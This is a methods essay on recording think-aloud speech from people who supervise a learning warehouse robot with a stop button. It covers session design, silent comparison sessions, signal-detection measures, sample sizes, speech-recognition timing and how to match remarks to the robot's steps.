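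Some practice stops should interrupt the overseer mid-sentence. A colleague can roll an empty cart into the robot's path while the overseer is talking, and the overseer should break off and press the button. Overseers are ready when they no longer finish their sentences before pressing it. This standard is better than a fixed amount of practice time, and much better than leaving practice to chance. In the driving study, assessors practiced until they reached the traffic. The standard deviation of practice time was 10.7 minutes, almost as large as the average, so some assessors must have had far less practice than others.

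Microphones need more checking than they usually get. Bazilinskyy and colleagues could not use two people's recordings, and an equipment failure ended another assessor's session after 11 minutes. Liu and colleagues' software had each player say a sentence and would not continue until it detected speech. This check catches a muted microphone, but not one that fails half an hour later or picks up mostly motor noise. In a warehouse, the experimenter should record a sentence with the robot running, play it back, and repeat the test at every break. A separate recorder in the overseer's pocket is an inexpensive backup. Another microphone that records the room may pick up horns and grinding wheels that the overseer reacts to but never mentions.

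Overseers also need to know that the equipment is recording. *PointAloud* (2026), which describes software for recording people as they think aloud, reports that users of such tools often don't know what the tool is capturing, and that they either miss its feedback or find it interrupts them. A steady light at the edge of the overseer's view should be enough. A pop-up message over the robot's camera feed would hide what they should be watching.

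Reminders are harder to get right for an overseer than for a game player. Ten seconds of silence is normal for someone watching a robot roll down an empty aisle, but with Liu and colleagues' timer, an overseer who spoke every 20 seconds would trigger about 120 reminders in 40 minutes. People also fall silent when the work gets difficult, and a timer prompts an overseer who has just seen a forklift the same way it prompts a bored one.

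It is therefore better for the experimenter to give the reminders, after perhaps a minute of silence and only when the robot has a clear path. The minute is a guess, and a team should adjust it to the job. If the team logs the time of each reminder, it can check later whether stops tend to follow them.

The experimenter should say almost nothing during the session except "keep talking." In *Discovering driver-vehicle coordination problems in future automated control systems* (Banks and Stanton, 2015), two drivers talked for about 20 minutes while a prototype system handled speed and steering, with an expert in the passenger seat to answer questions. The driver who was new to the system thought it was on when it was off. When told, this driver said, "Thanks for telling me because I didn't spot the lines," and said they would press the brake and start again.

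Banks and Stanton point out that the drive looked flawless from the outside and that only the commentary revealed such confusions, which is a good argument for recording speech. But the decision to brake apparently came from something another person in the car said. If the car had been a learning agent, it would have associated the braking with whatever was on the road.

Questions from the experimenter can prompt answers that may not reflect what the person was thinking at the time. When one of the driving assessors was asked where they looked during a takeover, they described "the 360-degree check," a habit taught to drivers and not necessarily a thought from that moment. Another experimenter asked whether an assessor still liked to check the mirrors while the system was on. The assessor said "Yes," and the published analysis quotes the exchange as evidence that assessors stayed engaged.

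*ParallelPilot* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring several coding agents at once, prepared questions to ask developers while they worked, including "What would make you intervene, redirect, or stop this session?" A developer who answers this has just made up a rule and may follow it for the rest of the session, so the question is better suited to an interview afterwards.

If an overseer asks whether the robot is behaving normally, the experimenter can simply say, "I'll answer that afterwards." Safety is the exception, so the experimenter should have a separate stop button. The log should show who pressed which button, so that nobody trains the robot on the experimenter's judgment by mistake.

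Who else can hear the overseer also matters. Ericsson and Simon note that people in company keep many thoughts to themselves, including their opinions of those around them. An overseer who stops the robot because a forklift driver is careless is unlikely to say so if the driver can hear. It helps to hold the session at some distance from other staff and to tell the overseer beforehand who will listen to the recording.

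There is little evidence on how long a session should be. The lengths in these studies seem to reflect practical limits, such as the size of a coding task or the length of a traffic jam. A reasonable starting point is 40 minutes followed by a break. The number of interventions may matter more than the length. The driving assessors took over unprompted about once every 13 or 14 minutes. At that rate, a 40-minute session yields about three interventions, and a team that wants thirty needs about ten sessions. Spreading the sessions over the agent's training is worthwhile because an overseer's reasons for stepping in may change as the agent improves.

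The setup should let the overseer stop the robot without having to speak first. If the robot then stays in place until the overseer releases it, the overseer has time to say a few words after the stop without being prompted.

### A script for the warehouse overseer

This script is for a session with a real robot, an overseer with a handheld stop button, and an experimenter who stands out of sight with a second button. The experimenter reads aloud the words in quotation marks.

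1. Before the overseer arrives, start the robot. Record a sentence on the headset and on the pocket recorder, and play both back. Test both stop buttons.

2. "Today you'll supervise the robot as you normally would. We're recording what you say, and only the two people analyzing the session will listen to it. The green light stays on while we record. You can stop the session at any time."

3. "While you work, say out loud whatever passes through your mind. Single words are fine. Don't plan what you say or explain it to anyone. If you need to act, act first and let the talking stop."

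4. "Let's practice. Please multiply 24 by 36 in your head, and think aloud while you do it." Then: "How many windows are there in your home?" If the overseer starts explaining, say, "No need to explain. Just say what comes to mind."

5. Have the overseer stop the robot five times in silence. Then send it down an empty aisle while the overseer talks, and have a colleague roll an empty cart into its path without warning. Repeat until the overseer has broken off in mid-sentence to press stop three times in a row.

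6. "Do you have any questions? Once we start, I can't answer questions about the robot until the end." Start the recording. Have the overseer press stop once and say "now," which gives the speech and the robot's log an event in common.

7. Run the session for 40 minutes. Say "Keep talking" only after a minute of silence, with a clear path ahead of the robot and no stop in the last 30 seconds. Write down the time. Answer any question with "I'll answer that afterwards." Use your own stop button only to prevent harm, and write that down too.

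8. Stop the robot and play back the last minute of both recordings. Keep the session whatever happened in it. Don't ask why the overseer stopped the robot until they have finished their last session with it.

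## Measuring the effect of speech with silent sessions

A robotics team can't predict from published experiments whether thinking aloud will change how its overseers intervene, because the effects differ from task to task. Each project therefore needs *silent comparison sessions*, in which overseers do the same task without speaking, similar to the silent group that Russo and colleagues recommended.

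A team that adds two or three silent sessions at the end of a project will probably find no effect of speech, even if there is one. Russo and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier comparisons that used suitable instructions. Seven were designed to test whether speaking changed performance, and four of those found at least a weak effect, mostly on speed. The other seven were side checks, and none found an effect. The side checks typically had fewer participants and trials, and some reported only accuracy or only speed.

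### Assigning the sessions

Each overseer should supervise one session in silence and one while thinking aloud. People differ in how fast they react and how readily they stop a robot, and comparing each person with themselves removes most of that variation. The risk is carryover, since someone who has just spent 40 minutes thinking aloud may go on narrating silently. Holding the two sessions on different days helps, as does having half the overseers do the silent session first.

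Session order also matters because, if overseers always spoke in the later session, a change that came with time on the task would look like an effect of speech. Quality-control inspectors, for example, often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) note in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that this is usually because inspectors become less willing to call an item faulty, not less able to spot one.

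The team should save a copy of the agent, switch off its learning, and use that copy in every session of the comparison. A learning agent usually gets into trouble less often as training goes on, so overseers would see fewer hazards in their second session. Balancing the order of silent and spoken sessions would not fully solve this, because each overseer's corrections would produce a slightly different agent. With a saved copy, the result applies to only one stage of training, so a team that plans to record speech for months should repeat the comparison with a later copy.

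The hazards have to match too. The simplest method is to divide supervision into short episodes, say 20 seconds each, that start from a fixed position. Some contain a hazard, such as a forklift approaching a crossing, and the rest are safe. Resetting the robot after each episode prevents one stop from changing what the overseer sees next. The team prepares two sets of similar difficulty, because overseers would recognize repeated episodes, and rotates them as follows:

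| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silent, set A | Speaking, set B |
| 2 | Silent, set B | Speaking, set A |
| 3 | Speaking, set A | Silent, set B |
| 4 | Speaking, set B | Silent, set A |

The silent and think-aloud sessions need the same proportion of hazards. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reanalyzed experiments in which drivers watched road videos lasting a third of a second and said whether each showed a hazard. Drivers missed more hazards when 4 percent of the videos showed one than when half did. Among drivers who got feedback on their answers, this lower proportion at least doubled the miss rate, even for the most dangerous quarter of hazards. When hazards were rare, drivers also needed a scene to look more dangerous before they would call it a hazard. On a scale from 0 to 1, this threshold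 rose by 0.30 with full feedback and by 0.13 with none.

Feedback has to be the same in silent and think-aloud sessions. If a robot hits a foam dummy whenever the overseer misses a hazard in a silent session, it should also do so when the overseer is speaking. Hazards will usually be more common in a test than at work, so the test may underestimate how many an overseer would normally miss. It can still show whether speaking makes a difference under test conditions.

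The overseer should wear the microphone in the silent sessions too, with the experimenter present. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of talking with the effect of being watched. If a team suspects that being watched matters, it can add a third condition with neither the microphone nor the experimenter.

### Four measures

*Time to intervention* runs from the start of the hazard to the press of the stop button. Researchers have to decide when each hazard starts before they look at the results, and this is difficult. Young and colleagues first set the start of each hazard at the point where a driver could tell it was unavoidable. But some people in an earlier experiment with the same clips had correctly identified hazards before that point, so the researchers made several starting times earlier. They ended each hazard's window at three standard deviations above the average response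 time.

Averaging response times for only the hazards that the overseer stopped can hide a delay from speaking, because the slowest responses may become misses and drop out of the average. Researchers can instead count a miss as slower than any stop and take each overseer's median response time, as long as the overseer stops more than half the hazards.

*Missed hazards* are those that end without a stop, and *needless interventions* are stops in safe episodes.

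Signal detection theory combines the two counts to separate how well people tell hazards from safe events from how willing they are to act. It assumes that each episode gives the overseer some impression of danger, and that they press stop when the impression exceeds a threshold. Hazards produce stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap. Let $H$ be the share of hazards stopped and $F$ the share of safe episodes stopped. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.9) = 1.28$. Then

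$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

*Sensitivity*, $d'$, is the distance between the overseer's average impression of hazards and their average impression of safe episodes. It is zero when the overseer can't tell the two apart. The *threshold*, $c$, is zero when the overseer favors neither response, positive when they lean toward letting the robot continue, and negative when they lean toward stopping it. In Excel, NORMSINV(H) − NORMSINV(F) gives $d'$.

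The formulas fail if an overseer stops every hazard or makes no needless stops, because $z(1)$ and $z(0)$ are infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a correction that adds 0.5 to the numbers of needed and needless stops, and 1 to the numbers of hazardous and safe episodes, so ten stops out of ten become 10.5 out of 11. Some researchers recommend applying it to everyone, not just to people with extreme scores.

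### An invented example

Suppose an overseer faces 50 hazards and 200 safe episodes in each condition.

| | Silent | Speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards stopped | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Needless stops | 20 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| $z(H)$ | 1.282 | 0.842 |
| $z(F)$ | −1.282 | −1.645 |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 2.56 | 2.49 |
| Threshold, $c$ | 0 | 0.40 |

Sensitivity barely changes but the threshold rises, so speech has made this overseer more reluctant to act but not noticeably worse at recognizing danger. Missed hazards double from 5 to 10, which matters far more in a warehouse than avoiding ten needless stops. Looking only at overall accuracy would be misleading, because it rises from 90 to 92 percent when the overseer talks.

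These figures are less precise than they look. For one overseer, the 95 percent interval for the rise in threshold runs from about 0.04 to 0.76. The interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a fall of 0.80 to a rise of 0.65, so a substantial loss of sensitivity is still possible. A team needs results from several overseers to tell whether there is one.

The threshold also depends on how the team divides the session. If it had cut the safe time into 10-second episodes, the silent overseer would have made 20 needless stops in 400 episodes, and $c$ would be 0.18 instead of 0. The rise caused by speaking would hardly change (0.38 instead of 0.40). A threshold of zero therefore doesn't mean that an overseer is well calibrated, but a team can compare thresholds between conditions if it divides every session the same way.

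Both measures assume that impressions of danger follow normal curves with the same spread for hazards and safe episodes. If the spreads differ, a change in threshold alone can alter $d'$. Checking whether the spreads are equal requires graded ratings of danger, but collecting them during supervision would give overseers another task that might change how they think.

### How many overseers

Suppose the team wants to detect a slowing of 0.2 seconds. For each overseer, it subtracts the silent time from the speaking time. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds across overseers, the number needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the slowing, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, is

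$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 32$$

At 250 episodes of 20 seconds per condition, that comes to about 89 hours of supervision.

The standard deviation of 0.4 depends partly on how many hazards each person faces. It could arise from standard deviations of 0.35 seconds in the true effect of speech between people and 1 second in each person's stop times, with 50 hazards per person in each condition. With only 10 hazards each, the team would need 64 overseers. Even with unlimited hazards, it would need about 25, because the effect of speech would still vary between people.

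Many robotics teams have only two or three overseers. These teams can't estimate how speech affects overseers in general, but they can find out whether it slows the people they have. With the same variation between stops, detecting a 0.2-second slowing in one person would take about 400 hazards in each condition, which is practical only in a simulator.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that speech is harmless. Suppose 12 overseers are 0.15 seconds slower on average when they speak. With the same standard deviation, the result is not significant, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.10 seconds faster to 0.40 seconds slower. A study of this size would miss a true 0.2-second slowing about two times in three.

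No study can show that the effect is exactly zero. In their final silent block, Young and colleagues found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations between people who had heard an expert's commentary and people who hadn't. They calculated that detecting such a small difference would take 3,436 people in each group.

A better approach is to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, and then test whether the data rule it out. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a procedure that uses two one-sided tests. If the limit is 0.2 seconds, one test asks whether the team can reject a slowing of 0.2 seconds or more, and the other whether it can reject a speeding-up of that size. Passing both shows that any difference is probably smaller than the limit. If speech truly has no effect, an 80 percent chance of passing requires

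$$n = (1.645 + 1.28)^2 \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 35$$

A more exact calculation adds one or two people to each of these totals, so 36 overseers, nine in each group of the rotation, would suit both purposes. To pass, the average difference would have to be within about 0.09 seconds of zero. A team concerned only about slowing can test for that alone, with about 25 people.

The number of overseers needed rises quickly if speech has a small effect. If the true slowing is 0.1 seconds, showing that it is below a limit of 0.2 seconds takes about 99 overseers. The team should set the limit based on how a delay would affect the robot and its training, since almost any study would pass with a generous limit.

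### What a delay does to the training data

Suppose the robot chooses ten actions a second and, as in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments, the training software treats every action the overseer doesn't block as acceptable. A 0.2-second delay then adds two unsafe actions to the acceptable examples at every stop. These are the last actions before the stop, when the robot is closest to the hazard.

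Even a silent overseer takes time to react. At ten steps per second, a reaction time of 0.8 seconds means that eight unsafe steps count as acceptable for each hazard, and speaking raises that to ten. Missing a hazard entirely mislabels more steps. If the hazard lasts three seconds, all 30 steps count as acceptable.

With the numbers of stops and misses from the invented example, mislabeled unsafe steps rise from 510 in silence to 700 with speech. The delay accounts for 80 of the extra steps and the five additional misses for 110. The team could reduce the mislabeling caused by delays by leaving the last second before each stop out of the acceptable examples. This wouldn't work for misses, because they leave no stop in the log.

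### What to do if speech has an effect

If the only effect of speech is to delay stops, the team can have overseers stay silent in urgent episodes. The team should choose the trigger for silence in advance, such as the robot entering a crossing, because judging which episodes are urgent would give overseers another decision to make. Overseers may also become more alert whenever they have to fall silent, so the team should also compare this arrangement with full silence. The recording will lack speech from the moments when a hidden cue may matter most.

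Alternatively, the team can record speech in a random sample of sessions, perhaps one in ten. Most of the training data then stays free of any effect from speech, even if the speaking sessions are included, and the recordings still show what overseers attend to at different stages of training.

The safest way to train the agent is on silent sessions only. The team then uses the speaking sessions to find out which sensors or labels are missing. This takes more of the overseers' time and assumes that people respond to roughly the same cues whether or not they are talking. It is the best option when speech changes the threshold, since the team can't correct for that afterwards. If the threshold rises, someone else should also be ready to stop the robot during the speaking sessions.

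### The silent dog controls

Speech that leaves interventions unchanged may also be unrelated to them. An overseer could recite a shopping list, for example, without affecting when they stop the agent. Behavior analysts, who study how behavior depends on its circumstances and consequences, have a set of checks for this problem called the *silent dog method*, after a Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective draws a conclusion from a dog's failure to bark. Hayes, White and Bissett (1998) argue in *Protocol analysis and the "silent dog" method* that certain patterns of results can show whether people are following rules they have given themselves.

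Cabello Luque and O'Hora (2016), in *Verbal Reports in the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, describe three controls, which would work as follows for an overseer:

- Thinking aloud should leave performance unchanged. The silent comparison sessions test this.
- Disrupting the overseer's inner speech should change performance. The overseer might repeat a string of numbers while supervising.
- Giving the recorded remarks to new overseers should change their performance in a consistent way that fits the content.

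Cabello Luque and O'Hora review a 1997 study by Taylor and O'Reilly in which children with developmental delays learned to shop by following spoken instructions. The children did about equally well whether they said the instructions aloud or stayed silent, but worse while repeating random numbers. The same instructions also helped other children learn. Cabello Luque and O'Hora list only six studies that explicitly used this method. Some skipped the third control, which tests the instructions on other people, and the disrupting tasks ranged from reciting the alphabet to solving math problems.

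A small study can easily pass the first control because it may have too few people to detect a difference. In *Human schedule performance, protocol analysis, and the "silent dog" methodology* (Cabello, Luciano and colleagues, 2004), 12 students moved a circle around a grid under two hidden rules. One rule required exactly eight key presses, and the other required a single press after a pause of at least three seconds. The researchers scored how well each student adapted to both rules and reported no obvious difference between speaking and silence, but each condition had only three people.

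Among the students who also did disrupting tasks, those who spoke averaged 0.68 and those who worked silently averaged 0.58. That gap is larger than the overall difference between students with disrupting tasks (0.63) and those without (0.71). The disrupting tasks clearly hurt performance while they lasted, at least at first, but this effect had faded by the end. Cabello and colleagues still treated the first two controls as satisfied. An equivalence test would have shown that three people per condition were too few to support that conclusion.

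The second control has a further problem in supervision, because mental arithmetic occupies the stage at which people choose responses and could delay a stop even if inner speech plays no part in the decision. Repeating a single word is a fairer test because it uses the voice but requires little thought. If an overseer's stops don't change during the repetition, the decisions to stop probably don't depend much on inner speech, as one might expect of an expert who recognizes a bad approach at a glance. A team should run this test in a simulator, since it is meant to show whether supervision gets worse.

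For the third control, the team could give some new overseers a transcript that mentions horns and others an unrelated one. If only those who read about horns stop the robot when a horn sounds, the remark is useful to someone doing the job. But people who have just read about horns may listen for them even if the original overseer never did, so this control is weak evidence about why that overseer pressed stop.

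## Matching speech to the agent's steps

Suppose the warehouse robot chooses ten actions a second. At 40.1 seconds into a session, a pedestrian comes into view at the far end of the aisle. A forklift horn sounds at 41.2 seconds. The overseer presses stop at 41.8 and starts to say "something's coming" at 43.1.

An engineer who matches the remark to the robot's step at 43.1 seconds will place it 19 steps after the horn. By then the robot has stood still for over a second, and the forklift may have rolled into view. If so, the remark would be paired with an image of the forklift, as if the overseer had reacted to something the camera could see rather than to the horn.

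Speech software can time the start of a word, usually to within a tenth of a second, but it can't determine when the overseer had the thought or which event prompted it. Both depend on *speech lag*, the time from a cue's appearance to the first word about it. The stop button press at 41.8 seconds narrows the timing a little, because a thought that led to the stop must have come earlier.

### One clock for the recording and the log

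The microphone, the stop button and the robot often run on separate clocks. In the script for the warehouse session, the overseer starts by saying "now" while pressing stop. This lines up the recordings only roughly, because the word and the button press can easily be a tenth of a second apart. A short beep is more precise if the robot's computer plays it near the microphone and logs the time.

A second beep at the end of the session shows whether the clocks have drifted. A recorder whose clock runs fast by 50 parts per million gains 0.12 seconds in 40 minutes, which is more than one step. If the audio is 2.30 seconds ahead of the log at the first beep and 2.42 seconds ahead at the second, the engineer subtracts 2.36 seconds from the timestamp of a word spoken halfway through and corrects the other timestamps by linear interpolation.

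The log should record when the camera took each image, not when the image reached the computer. If images take 200 milliseconds to cross a wireless network and the log records their arrival, every image will appear two steps late.

Compressing the audio can also shift its timing. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, passed speech through several formats used for phone calls and measured the delay each added. Most added little or none, but MP3 at a low sampling rate delayed the speech by 138 milliseconds. A team should keep the original uncompressed recording and turn off any setting that skips silences, since every skipped pause moves the rest of the speech earlier.

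### What transcription leaves out

Most speech recognition software tidies speech by leaving out filler words such as "um". *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) reports that only 7 percent of the transcripts that Whisper, a widely used recognizer from OpenAI, produced for one dataset contained any filler words. This is an improvement for most purposes, but an overseer might say "uh" on noticing a problem and find the words a second later, so the omitted sound could be the earliest sign that they had noticed it. In the ARC-AGI-3 recordings, Liu and colleagues found that players sometimes expressed an insight only as an interjection.

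Newer recognizers have the same problem. Qwen3-ASR transcribed only 6.6 percent of the fillers ("uh" and "um") in meeting recordings, according to Kim (2026), in *UMAI*. Kim built an add-on that uses the recognizer's internal activity to find the missing fillers and inserts them without changing any other words. With the add-on, the recognizer transcribed 74 percent of the fillers, about 93 percent of the fillers in the output were correct, and processing took 14 percent longer.

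The add-on did even better on recordings of one person reading conversations aloud, where the share reached 95 percent. However, Kim had used those recordings to choose a setting, and an overseer's muttering is probably more like the meetings. The add-on also looks only for "uh" and "um," so it won't restore a missing "hm" or "oh."

Prompting Whisper to keep fillers is riskier. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that a prompt can make Whisper more likely to include them, but often makes it add words that nobody said. If Whisper added the word "forklift" just before a stop, it would look like a reason for the stop.

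An easier solution is to look for gaps in the transcript. When Whisper drops a sound, it usually leaves a gap in time between the surrounding pieces of text. An engineer can list the gaps that fall within a few seconds of each stop and listen to the recording at those points. A 40-minute session has about three stops, so this takes very little time.

Background noise makes speech recognizers miss or mistake more words. In *FA-Bench*, Chu, Dong and colleagues (2026) added noise, music, other voices and echo to recordings of conversation. The average share of wrong words across the systems they tested rose from 12.6 to 17.7 percent. They didn't test motors or horns, so a team should check the transcript of a few minutes of speech recorded in its own warehouse.

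Overlapping speech causes more trouble. In recordings of children talking with adults, the error rate of a system based on Whisper's large model rose from 27.8 to 46.2 percent as overlap increased, according to *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026). Most of the added errors were missed words. The researchers had trained the system on speech without overlap, so another system might make fewer errors.

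The words that are transcribed may also have the wrong timestamps. In *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* (2026), the software timed short stretches of overlapping speech as if people had spoken one after the other. In long stretches, it gave every word the same timestamp.

An overseer's speech may overlap with a radio, a colleague or the experimenter saying "keep talking." Recording the overseer and the experimenter on separate channels partly solves this. If the overlap is near a stop, someone should time the words by hand.

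### How accurately software times each word

A transcript timed only by sentence is too coarse for matching speech to the agent's steps. *Forced alignment* takes a transcript and finds where each word starts and ends in the audio.

WhisperX (Bain, Huh and colleagues, 2023) uses the transcription model Whisper and a separate sound model to find when each word was spoken. It first detects where someone is speaking and cuts the recording at quiet points into pieces of about 30 seconds. Whisper transcribes each piece. The sound model then estimates which speech sound each short slice of audio contains, and the software finds the best way to fit the transcript's sounds to those slices in order. WhisperX uses the start of a word's first sound as the start of the word. If the sound model has no category for a sound, WhisperX gives that sound the time of the nearest one it can place.

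Bain and colleagues accepted a word's timing if it matched the human timing to within 200 milliseconds, or two of the robot's steps, so their tests couldn't reveal smaller errors. More recent studies measure how far word timings are, on average, from times people marked by hand. The table gives this distance in milliseconds, with the correct transcript supplied.

| Tool | Read speech (Zolkepli) | Phone calls (Zolkepli) | Conversation in quiet (Chu and colleagues) | Conversation in noise (Chu and colleagues) |
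|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhisperX | 46.9 | 53.7 | 41.7 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-ForcedAligner | 30.1 | 42.3 | 33.8 | 50.8 |
| Montreal Forced Aligner | 19.1 | 36.5 | 21.3 | 35.6 |
| Zolkepli's aligner | 10.5 | 23.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

Zolkepli trained the last of these on 47 hours of speech in which people had placed or corrected every word boundary. The public version had an error of 16.0 milliseconds on phone calls. There is little room for improvement, because people who marked word boundaries in one collection of conversations differed by 26 milliseconds on average.

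Some of the error is consistent. WhisperX typically starts words 60 milliseconds late on read speech. Its alignment model is of a type that learns the order of characters but not exactly when each one begins, and such models tend to respond partway into a word. Whisper's own word times are about 150 milliseconds early, according to Chu and colleagues. They are early at both ends of the word, so checking durations wouldn't reveal the error. Seven of the eight commercial services they examined for this start words late, three of them by more than 50 milliseconds.

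An aligner's accuracy in quiet conditions is a poor predictor of its accuracy in noise. MAPS ranked third of 14 aligners on clean read speech, with an error of 25.5 milliseconds, but last once Chu and colleagues added noise, with an error of 110 milliseconds.

All the tools in the table are good enough for matching speech to the robot's steps. Replacing WhisperX with the best of them would improve the timing by less than half a step, whereas speech lag can easily vary by half a second from one remark to the next.

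WhisperX's release notes, as copied by Gitpedia (2026), describe a fault that placed all the words at the start of a segment, during the silence before anyone spoke. Versions released on March 10, 2026 fixed it. An overseer often says a few words after a long silence, so this fault could have made remarks appear to come before the events that prompted them. A team should note which version it used and compare WhisperX's timestamps with about 50 word starts marked by hand.

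### Dividing speech into utterances

The engineer next has to decide which words belong together. Splitting the speech at pauses is simple, but people can mention several things in one breath. If the overseer says, "Coming up to the crossing, fine, there's a horn, forklift," the utterance may have started before the horn sounded. The engineer should measure the lag from the horn to "there's a horn," where the overseer first mentions it.

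A reasonable method is to split the speech at pauses of about half a second, though that length is a guess, and then have a person divide any piece that contains more than one thought. A speech-detection program should find the pauses, because some aligners report pauses that aren't there. Zolkepli examined a large collection of Malaysian speech that had been processed with a popular aligner on its default settings. The aligner placed a gap of at least a tenth of a second at about half of the word boundaries, but someone was speaking in at least 85 percent of those gaps.

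### Why speaking first makes matching easy

In *EgoTL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) matched think-aloud speech to actions. They recruited 50 volunteers at two American universities to wear head cameras while doing household tasks, such as putting a box of biscuits in the fridge. They recorded 400 episodes, each two to four minutes long.

A volunteer began by stating the task, the plan and their current location. They then announced every movement before making it, such as "I am turning left" or "I am pulling the fridge handle with my right hand." They had practiced until they could do this consistently in complete sentences.

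WhisperX supplied the time of each word. Whenever more than two seconds passed without speech, the software started a new clip, and the words spoken in the clip determined its label. For example, "I am walking straight" produced a clip labeled "walking straight."

This works because the volunteers controlled when they spoke and when they acted. They could pause after one action, announce the next and then do it, so a remark nearly always described the next action. Liu, Li and colleagues don't report how accurate the word times were, but the clips are long enough that an error of 50 milliseconds, or even half a second, would rarely attach a remark to the wrong action.

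They used the recordings to train and test models that interpret video. One model's average score on five kinds of multiple-choice question rose from 47 to 68 percent after training on about 1,200 questions from the dataset. This suggests the labels were useful, but it is weaker evidence that they were accurate, because most of the test questions also came from the volunteers' speech.

An urgent stop reverses the order, with the horn first, then the button press, then the words. Under the EgoTL rule, if the overseer had last spoken at 40.5 seconds, the 2.6 seconds of silence would start a new clip at 43.1 seconds. That clip would contain the remark and a stationary robot. The pedestrian, the horn and the stop would be in the previous clip.

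Making overseers speak first would restore the order but delay the stop. Even then, the words would show what the overseer was about to do, and the engineer would still have to work out when the cue appeared. In one example from Liu, Li and colleagues, a speaker who had planned to walk straight ahead says that a chair is in the way. The speaker must have noticed the chair before saying this, but the timestamp doesn't show how long before.

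The obstacles were also less surprising than they would be in a warehouse, because the volunteers created them. Liu, Li and colleagues asked each volunteer to introduce at least one obstacle that wasn't in the spoken plan, such as a bag in front of the fridge. Someone who placed the bag has more time to prepare a remark about it than an overseer who hears a horn.

### How long it takes to mention a cue

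In laboratory experiments, people usually take about 0.6 to 1 second to start naming a picture of a familiar object. In 2000, Griffin and Bock found that people describing a scene began looking at each object a little less than a second before naming it.

An overseer will often take longer to speak than people in naming experiments, who know that they have to name something. The overseer has to notice the cue, judge whether it matters and perhaps press stop before saying anything. The instruction to act first and let the talking stop adds to the delay. An overseer may also finish a thought before speaking, like Bainbridge's furnace operators, who completed their review before mentioning a change in power use.

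Some remarks come before the event, such as "If it drifts left again, I'm stopping it." Others come much later because the person needs time to understand what happened. In a study by Liu and colleagues, game players first showed that they understood a rule an average of 91 actions after it first took effect, though the researchers caution against treating this delay as a reaction time. A model of speech lag suits cues that people recognize almost immediately, like a horn.

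Researchers who train agents on live human feedback have faced a similar problem, because the agent has taken more steps by the time a rating arrives. Knox and Stone's TAMER, published in 2009, learns to predict how a person will rate the agent's behavior. To account for this delay, Deep TAMER, a later version for more complex observations, links each rating to the steps the agent took between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier.

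*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed delay for each game to match people's ratings to the agent's steps. Fifty people watched an agent play three games and rated it continuously by moving a mouse. The researchers shifted the ratings back by 2 seconds in a bowling game and by 1 second in two games set in mazes, because those delays had worked best when they tried the system themselves.

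Applying these rules to the remark at 43.1 seconds gives very different answers:

- Deep TAMER's window runs from 39.1 to 42.9 seconds. It includes the pedestrian and the horn, so it can't separate them, and 11 of its 38 steps come after the stop.
- A 2-second shift points to 41.1 seconds, within one step of the horn.
- A 1-second shift points to 42.1 seconds, after the overseer had already pressed the button.

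After ten minutes of human feedback and ten more with a model imitating that feedback, agents in the maze games achieved success rates up to 30 percent higher than agents trained without people. A rough estimate of the delay is evidently good enough when an agent receives a constant stream of ratings, because many of the errors average out. A wrong match matters more when an overseer stops the robot, which may happen only three times in a session. Delays are also probably longer and more variable in speech than in mouse movements, because speakers have to find words.

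Zhang, Ji and colleagues also found that people with faster reflexes trained better agents in a game of hide-and-seek. They suggest that quick ratings matched the agent's actions more closely. If so, using the same delay for everyone puts slower people at a disadvantage, and a team should estimate speech lag for each overseer.

### Working out what prompted the remark

Suppose the team has measured this overseer's speech lag and found a mean of 1.9 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. Let $w$ be the time when the remark began, $t_i$ the time of possible cue $i$, and $p_i$ the probability of that cue before considering the timing. If $g$ is the distribution of speech lags, then

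$$P(\text{cue } i) = \frac{p_i\, g(w - t_i)}{\sum_j p_j\, g(w - t_j)}$$

The horn came 1.9 seconds before the remark, which is the average lag. The pedestrian appeared 3.0 seconds before it, which is 2.2 standard deviations longer than average. If lags are normally distributed, the horn's lag is about 11 times as likely as the pedestrian's ($e^{2.2^2/2} = 11.2$). If the two cues were otherwise equally likely to have prompted the remark, the probability that the horn did is about 92 percent.

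That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Change | Probability of the horn |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Lags follow a lognormal curve, with a longer tail of slow remarks | 90% |
| The remark is equally likely to be about an unlisted cue, at any time in the last five seconds | 75% |
| Pedestrians are four times as likely as horns to prompt a remark | 74% |
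| The standard deviation of the lag is 1 second | 65% |
| The pedestrian becomes a concern only at 41.0 seconds, on turning toward the robot | 52% |

The last row is the most worrying because it requires no error in the recording or the lag. The pedestrian came into view at 40.1 seconds, but someone at the far end of an aisle may not be worth mentioning until they turn, so the engineer has to decide which moment counts as the cue. A sudden sound has a clear start, but many cues that overseers react to develop gradually. For those, testing several starting times is better than reporting one probability.

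The button press adds some evidence, since the overseer stopped the robot 0.6 seconds after the horn and 1.7 seconds after the pedestrian appeared. If stops come 0.8 seconds after a cue on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second, the press raises the horn's probability only from 92 to about 94 percent. The gain is even smaller if slow stops tend to come with slow remarks, because the two times then partly repeat the same information.

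The press is more useful for ruling out possible causes of a stop. If the forklift came into view at 42.3 seconds, it couldn't have caused one at 41.8. But it could have prompted the remark, so the engineer should include it when working out what the overseer was talking about.

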